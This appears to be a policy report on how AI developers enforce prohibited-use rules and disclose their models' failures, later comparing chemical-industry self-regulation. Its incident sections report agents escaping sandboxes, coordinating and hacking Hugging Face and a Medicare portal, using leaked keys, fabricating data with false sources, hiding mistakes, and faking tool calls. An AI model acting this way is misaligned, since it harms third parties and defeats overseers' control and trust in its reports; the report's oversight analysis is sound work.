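Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the company's prohibited-use policy part of its contract with each user. If a user breaks the policy, Anthropic can warn them or slow, suspend or close their account. Like any party to a contract, it could also sue, but it would have to show its own losses, and most of the losses from a scam run with Claude fall on the victim.

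The victim of a prohibited use normally can't enforce the policy, and the contract may protect the developer from the victim's claims. Klyman quotes a clause in the licence for Meta's Llama models that requires a user to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over that user's activities. Klyman sees these policies partly as a way for companies to shift responsibility to users.

Developers of open-weight models usually include the policy in a copyright licence. This is a weaker basis for enforcement, because it is unclear whether copyright protects trained parameters. Some lawyers also doubt that a developer could sue someone who got the model from another user and never dealt with the developer.

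Even so, the contract influences one large group, business customers. Klyman expects them mostly to comply, even when nobody is checking, because their legal departments dislike breaking agreements. Klyman doubts that the terms change the behaviour of ordinary individuals much. They are also unlikely to deter criminals, who already risk legal penalties far heavier than a closed account.

### Refusals, filters and bans

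For everyone else, the developer has to rely on technical enforcement, which usually has several layers. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If a user gets past this training by disguising the request as a classroom exercise, a classifier may still block the reply. The developer can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. The weaker model gives less capable help to a malicious user, and an honest user whose request looked suspicious still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

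An attacker may divide a prohibited task into small questions that each look harmless. To catch this, developers monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many requests over time. They can then ban the user, and Anthropic's policy forbids banned users from opening another account.

Developers use identity checks to deny access to some people and grant it to others. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let professionals apply for access with adjusted safeguards, so that a security tester, for example, can do work that the filters would otherwise block.

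Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications before going ahead, according to the changelog in its policy. They had to register them until that November. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Checking every product in advance would hardly be practical for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the change means OpenAI now usually learns of a prohibited use after it has begun. Its November 2026 policy again requires prior approval for national security work and for platforms that give other people direct access to its models.

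Rewording a request can defeat a model's safety training, and outsiders have also found ways to remove it. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers did so by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own paid service. These experiments, from 2024 or earlier, show that a determined person could get past the safeguards of the time, but they didn't measure how many people did. Developers have since strengthened their defences.

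### Why most alarms are false

Prohibited requests are hard to police, even with a very good filter, because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100 million requests break the policy, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 990 prohibited requests and about 100,000 permitted ones.

| | Prohibited | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
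| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter misses only ten prohibited requests, but about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. If *r* is the share of requests that are prohibited, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

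*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If 1 in 100,000 requests were prohibited, a filter that caught all of them but also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless requests would be right in only about 1% of its flags. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests.

Human reviewers would need almost 3,400 hours to sort the flags at two minutes each. If the 100 million requests arrived every day, the developer would need about 420 full-time reviewers.

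A second automatic check is cheaper. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will again flag 980 of the prohibited requests and 100 of the harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags will be correct. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A nurse's question about a lethal dose of a painkiller resembles a poisoner's, and the second check may well misread it for the same reason as the first.

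Looking at whole accounts also helps. Suppose a million harmless accounts each make 100 requests, and 50 malicious accounts each make 20 prohibited requests. The developer reviews any account with at least three flags. If errors are independent, it will catch practically all the malicious accounts and only about 150 harmless ones, so about one review in four finds an offender. Developers care so much about people who spread their activity over several accounts because an offender who made two prohibited requests from each of ten accounts would never reach three flags on any of them.

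### The cost to honest users and researchers

In the example, false alarms affect only one harmless request in a thousand, but they are not spread evenly among users. People asking about recipes will hardly notice the filter, while toxicologists, security engineers and crime novelists will meet it often. If all 100,000 false alarms fell on a million harmless requests from people in such fields, the filter would block a tenth of those requests.

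The rules can also be too broad. Klyman points out that a ban on drug-related content might prevent charities from giving drug users advice on reducing harm, which is best practice. Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbade using the model to operate heavy machinery if this risked injury, but didn't define "heavy machinery". A company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot might therefore have broken the policy.

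A developer can reduce these problems by relaxing the filter, but then it will miss more misuse. The choice is especially hard in biology because the same experiment may help to make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's latest models have stronger safeguards that restrict biological research with possible uses in weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Scientists can apply for verified access, though those without an institution may find it harder to qualify.

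Researchers who study the safeguards also have to try to beat a filter to find out whether it works, which the policy forbids. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to punish such work. OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic's bans attempts to get round its safeguards without prior authorisation.

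The companies have a reason for these rules, since any attacker could claim to be a researcher. But the rules also let a developer decide who is allowed to check its enforcement. An outsider who tests without permission risks losing the account needed for the test.

### What the developers report catching

Most of the evidence on enforcement therefore comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps built to defraud users and surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents. CyberScoop also highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws.

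Only one of these operations, in which people copied a model's abilities to train another, used a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may have kept offenders away from these models. But Anthropic had only begun selling a Fable model to the general public in June, and it could report only the misuse it had detected.

OpenAI has published such reports for two and a half years. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned for trying to manipulate American debates about technology. One group had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.

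OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

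The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

The bans did some good. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI passed information about both campaigns to the authorities and publicly exposed activity that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Outsiders would have found the link to Russia harder to make without access to the operators' conversations with ChatGPT. A regulator would not normally see those conversations, so this is an advantage of having the developer enforce the rules.

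The policies have a weaker record of preventing misuse, however. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got in by using VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranian campaign had been placing articles for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it, although the operators may have started using ChatGPT late in that period. The first article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month of the report.

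OpenAI also saw only part of the Russian operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used OpenAI's models mainly to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. Much of what the research centre published was its employees' own work. OpenAI found both campaigns strikingly similar to those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. Losing ChatGPT may therefore have slowed the operators without stopping them.

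### Why a count of bans says little about what got through

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans show that the company enforces those rules, but not how many offending accounts it missed. It would have missed about 90 if it caught 90% of them, and more than 82,000 if it caught 1%. A rise in bans next year could come from more misuse or from better detection.

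The case studies can't settle the question either. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so they aren't a representative sample even of the misuse it detected.

Developers could produce better evidence by estimating how many malicious accounts they miss. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Similarly, suppose a developer's automatic filters find 500 malicious accounts, its investigators independently find 400, and 200 accounts are on both lists. The filters have found half of the accounts the investigators found. If they have also found half of all malicious accounts, the total is about 1,000. The two methods together have found 700, so about 300 remain. The true number would probably be higher, because a careful offender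 is likely to escape both methods.

A more direct way is to hire testers to pose as offenders and count how many the developer catches. An outside assessor could run such a trial if the developer agreed. The results would show what share of the testers the developer missed, which a list of banned accounts cannot show.

Some developers have not disclosed basic facts about how they enforce their policies. Klyman cites a May 2024 comparison in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general details of enforcement. Only 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. It may have had no violations, not looked for them, or dealt with them under other rules. These figures are more than two years old, and some practices have improved. For example, OpenAI's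 current policy lets users appeal. But threat reports about a few striking cases are much less informative than the regular statistics that social media companies publish on enforcement.

### Users beyond the developer's reach

All of these methods require the developer to see what users are doing. With an open-weight model, it normally can't, and users can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released the weights of their main model. Their policies contained an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for the other developers. Klyman offers several explanations, including that some developers share standard licences and that a company has less to lose from a ban it can't enforce.

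Intermediaries can also separate the developer from the user. Many companies get models through cloud services, and others build a model into their own products. Anthropic's policy applies to all of these users, but the intermediary may be the only company that deals with them directly. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven developers whose rules differed substantially. Klyman found little evidence that such services enforced each developer's rules separately. OpenAI's new requirement that intermediaries get its approval should give it more control over who they are, but it will still depend on them to monitor their customers.

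A banned user can go to another provider. Suppose five companies sell similar models and each has a 90% chance of stopping a particular criminal. If the chances are independent, someone who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Developers can lower that chance by sharing what they learn about offenders, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate, but they can't do much about a competitor that permits the use. The criminal can also bypass all five companies if a capable enough open-weight model exists.

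If the strongest models are well guarded, an attacker who is banned and moves to another provider has to use a weaker model. Forcing an attacker to use a year-old model is somewhat useful, especially when a newer model can do something that older ones can't. The ban stops helping once an unguarded model can do the same thing.

Finally, a ban on harmful uses doesn't address harm that no user intended. Someone who asks an honest question about medication and receives a dangerous answer has broken no rule, and neither has the owner of an agent that attacks a stranger's computer without being told to. Klyman also mentions people in distress who ask a model for help with harming themselves. The policies forbid such requests, but treating vulnerable people as rule-breakers gives them a responsibility they are poorly able to bear. In all these cases, safety depends on how the model behaves rather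 than on what the user has promised.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

So far the offenders have been people almost everyone would want to stop. In 2026, Anthropic tried to hold a national government, its largest kind of customer, to restrictions that the government rejected.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Department's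 systems a supply chain risk. The Department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Department argues that it shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for refusing the term and for criticising the government in public.

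Two federal courts have reached different conclusions about different parts of the dispute. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order permanently blocked the government's instructions to other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and to military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it. The order left the Department itself free to stop using Claude.

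On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. It held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling. The decision also covers contractors' work on the Department's systems. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

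Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the Department as a customer. The Department can look for another supplier, so keeping the bans did not by itself prevent either use.

### Who should decide what is prohibited?

The courts had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether Anthropic's restrictions were right or whether a company should be setting them.

The Department has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a government and Congress can investigate the armed forces, but neither can remove Anthropic's management. Klyman raises the same objection to prohibited-use policies in general. Developers write them without input from users or outside partners, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, and nobody chose these companies to decide how everyone else may use a general-purpose technology. An officer also has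 good reason not to want a supplier's lawyers deciding in the middle of an operation whether the armed forces may use the software.

On the other side, a use may be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it. If a contract permits every lawful use, the developer's policy adds no protection to existing law. The developer may also know better than its customer how the product fails. Since companies can't fully predict how their models will behave in new conditions, refusing to let a model choose human targets is a defensible judgement about the product as well as a moral position.

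Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether existing law on surveillance and autonomous weapons is good enough. People who think it is will see Anthropic's bans as interference by an unelected company, while others will see them as one of the few limits available. In this dispute the voluntary measure was stricter than the law, so binding rules are not automatically safer. But if Congress enacted the same two limits, they would apply to every supplier, and the Department could not escape them by changing vendors.

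Developers' own bans on military use have not lasted well. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its policy's ban on use for "military and warfare", reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. In its changelog, OpenAI described that month's revision only as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for specific services. It now permits national security work that it has approved. It requires customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force, and its principles restrict mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to give way on the same two subjects. How much OpenAI's restrictions prevent will depend on the wording of each contract.

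Both companies' policies allow such contracts. OpenAI can grant exceptions to chosen partners case by case, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions to a government's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. These exceptions may be sensible, since a rule written for the general public will not always suit a defence ministry. But neither policy commits the company to publish the terms of these contracts, so a member of the public who reads that Claude may not be used for battlefield management can't tell whether the ban applies to any particular army.

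## What do recent incidents show about relying on developers to report their own failures?

A developer gains much more credit for announcing that it caught a fraudster using its model than for announcing that the model itself broke into someone else's computers. OpenAI repeatedly had incidents of the second kind in 2026, mostly with models it was still training or testing. Most of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI, although outsiders revealed two of them first.

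### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test that might be stored there.

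*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites METR figures showing that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents already had a correct answer. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked their method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

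The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to the message board | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over a shared internal service | OpenAI's security team, which makes repairs; hacking tests resume on July 7 |
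| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI model | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still does not know that its own agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert reveals agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team |
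| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI told the victim the same day it made the connection and told the public the next day, but its failure came earlier. The first sightings were more than six weeks before the break-in, and the managers who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the message board that colleagues had already seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

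Hugging Face made a mistake too. Its security software recognised the attack but rated it too low to alert the on-call team.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

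OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after searching the records of billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that by September 24 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had described the breach in a speech to the United Nations. Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

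Services Australia therefore waited 83 days to be told. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia, and during that time it published its long account of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. But the portal still had the flaw in September, and anyone else who found it could have used it while OpenAI kept it secret. The Australian government also caused delay by taking nine days to pass an email to the prime minister's office.

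### What OpenAI published

OpenAI began regularly reporting its models' misbehaviour after researchers revealed an incident. On September 4, a team led by the Nightingale Collective showed that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

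OpenAI published the framework on September 16 with six cases (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16, it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

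In one case, an agent that needed county earnings figures searched the web for other people's leaked access keys and used one. When that failed, it made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. Another model put its own file online so it could cite the file as a source. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model wrote notes telling their later selves to hide mistakes, and often followed them. OpenAI suspects that the training had rewarded deceptive answers.

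### What the disclosures show in OpenAI's favour

OpenAI published a good deal that it could have kept private. In July, as AI executives demanded an explanation, it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). The 37-page report, released about a month later, described the missed warnings and the finding that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, enough access to write a separate 91-page analysis.

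Some victims would probably never have learned of a breach without OpenAI's help. Services Australia had not noticed the agent in its portal, and OpenAI has been notifying dozens of other organisations. Only OpenAI, which ran the agents, could have searched billions of runs for such cases.

OpenAI's disclosures brought it legal trouble. Fifteen states demanded answers in early August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and lawsuits followed. A competitor that searched its records less thoroughly would have had fewer cases to publish and might have looked safer. OpenAI's 19 cases therefore do not show that its models behave worse than other companies' models. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

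### Logs, labels and timing

OpenAI warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". One reason is that it does not watch everything. In the training runs behind two of the published cases, its monitors covered 20% of samples. If a behaviour occurs in *n* samples and the monitor recognises it whenever it looks, the chance of catching it at least once is

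1 − 0.8ⁿ.

The chance of detection is 89% for a behaviour that occurs ten times and 20% for one that occurs once. Partial monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated misbehaviour, but it is poor at catching a serious failure that happens once, such as the Medicare breach, which one agent caused on one morning.

The company also decides which records outsiders may examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but leaves out the sightings in late May, the June 27 decision to let the test continue and the investigation after July 19. The outsiders could therefore say little about why the staff did not stop the agents, although they could say much about why the agents misbehaved. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary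 on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including almost none of the employees' reasoning, a serious omission from an account of missed warnings.

A developer may change its explanation of an incident after disclosing it. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. It described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards finding that they were in a simulation. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but for six weeks the public had only the explanation that reflected better on the company.

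A company may have good reasons to delay publication. OpenAI said that reviewing its enormous logs would take months, and publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it would help other attackers. But neither reason explains why a victim should wait a month for a private email. Outsiders also cannot tell from the publication dates whether a company was investigating, protecting the victim or waiting for a better moment to publish.

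### How many incidents stay hidden

In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, published a much larger number than OpenAI's 19. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed 28 by then, at most 35% of the total. Some of the undisclosed cases may be trivial, but the state cannot check because, the Attorney General alleges, OpenAI refused to provide details of them all.

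Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University compare such cases to the "dark figure" in criminology, the crimes that never reach official statistics. They studied 18 incidents from 2026 at several organisations and found repeated signs of undercounting. For example, Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, used public web records to show that agents were probing websites for weaknesses as early as March, two months before the earliest incident a developer had disclosed. The study covers only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it cannot estimate how large the dark figure is.

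Lemieux and Abouzeid also argue that the law does little to reduce this reliance on developers. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but they think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside the definition, though they leave a firm conclusion to a legal analysis. The statute covers four kinds of event, and three of OpenAI's cases are enough to test the claim.

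| Event covered by SB 53 | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach | Notes to conceal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or bodily injury | No | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No known harm on this scale | No known harm on this scale | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No |
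| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No reported deception of OpenAI | Deception, but probably not enough added risk |

Only the last row arguably covers any of these cases. The first three don't apply because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and a break-in that exposes passwords and private code does not come close to $1 billion in damage.

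A regulator could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI designed that test to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not evasion of OpenAI's own controls or an attack on another company. METR found agents experimenting with faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, which might count as deceiving the developer. The regulator could also cite OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world as evidence of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents had mostly evaded its controls without deceiving anyone.

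Lemieux and Abouzeid are therefore probably right about most of the incidents, and their caution about the rest is justified. A developer could lose control of an agent and let it break into a foreign government's server without having to report it to California. European rules might also fail to cover the internal model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

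### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits in San Francisco's state court rely on older, more general laws. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first on September 29 (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants the court to order OpenAI to keep its agents from hacking again (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

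LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. A state law in force since January bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. LASST may find it harder to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The sightings in late May and the alert of June 27 support this, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

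Bonta filed the second suit on November 16. California alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about how safely it tested its models. It seeks an injunction, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the fine would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The fine could be far larger if the court counted each user OpenAI had misled as a separate violation.

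Both suits are at an early stage, and their claims are unproven. OpenAI calls the first "completely without merit" and says the second singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from California's investigation. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents, so even an official with legal powers has struggled to see the records.

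### What an outsider would need

Suppose an outsider wanted to know how often a company's agents escape its control. A simple estimate is

failure rate = *N* / (*d* × *R*),

where *N* is the number of failures the company has found, *d* is the share of all failures that it finds, and *R* is the number of runs in which a failure could have happened. For OpenAI, *N* is now a little over 80. If the company finds every failure and all of, say, a billion runs gave agents a chance to escape, the rate is about 1 in 12 million. If it finds a fifth of them and only a million runs gave agents the chance, the rate is 1 in 2,500. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out either answer. The AI Security Institute's report on its July hacking test is unusually informative because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong.

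An outsider would also need to know how many escape attempts the safeguards stopped. If two companies each reported ten escapes, but one had 1,000 attempts and the other had 20, the first company's safeguards would have stopped 99% of attempts and the second's only half. But the first company's models would also be trying to escape far more often, so it would be in much greater trouble if its safeguards failed.

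These counts are of little use unless companies count the same things. OpenAI publishes cases of "misalignment", the AI Security Institute counts "unsanctioned" actions, California counts losses of control in its complaint, and SB 53 covers only critical safety incidents. A common definition would have to state whether an attempted break-in counts, and whether 700 agents attacking one company count as one incident or 700.

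A deadline would keep companies from choosing when to report their failures. If companies had to report within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it did. But such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and it gives companies a slight incentive not to look for failures. Companies would therefore also need a time limit for reviewing their agents' records.

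Finally, somebody outside the company needs access to the logs, because only the logs can show how many runs there were and how many failures the monitors missed. The logs need not be public, since they contain other people's data and details of security flaws. But the access has to cover the period before an incident as well as the incident itself. In the Hugging Face case, investigators would have needed logs from May onward.

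## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have all regulated part of their own conduct for long enough that outsiders can judge the results. AI developers' voluntary measures most resemble the chemical industry's scheme, which is also the one researchers have studied most closely.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

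In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

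*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme, whose members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed the company's own assessment of its progress. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

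King and Lenox could test the programme because US law makes factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. For each facility they calculated total emissions as

*E* = Σ *w*ₓ*e*ₓ,

where *e*ₓ is the number of pounds of chemical *x* released and *w*ₓ is a weight for how toxic it is. The weight is 1 divided by the size of spill at which the law requires emergency action. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of its size and type.

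Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members also cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore concluded only that members did not improve faster than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully report large cuts even though non-members had done at least as well.

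### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that this work's stricter analysis depended on the few plants whose owners had joined or left, and that it used output figures that plants reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

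The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), accounted for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It used factors that make a company more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question, such as conditions at the company's other plants. This method gave a worse result for the programme. Members' plants released an estimated 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership cancelled out three to four years of progress.

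The same two researchers produced the best evidence in the programme's favour. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. When they used a second method, matching similar plants, the estimated fall was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The larger figure depends heavily on the statistical model. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The model implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme. This effect was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Responsible Care probably prevented some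 accidents, but the number is very uncertain.

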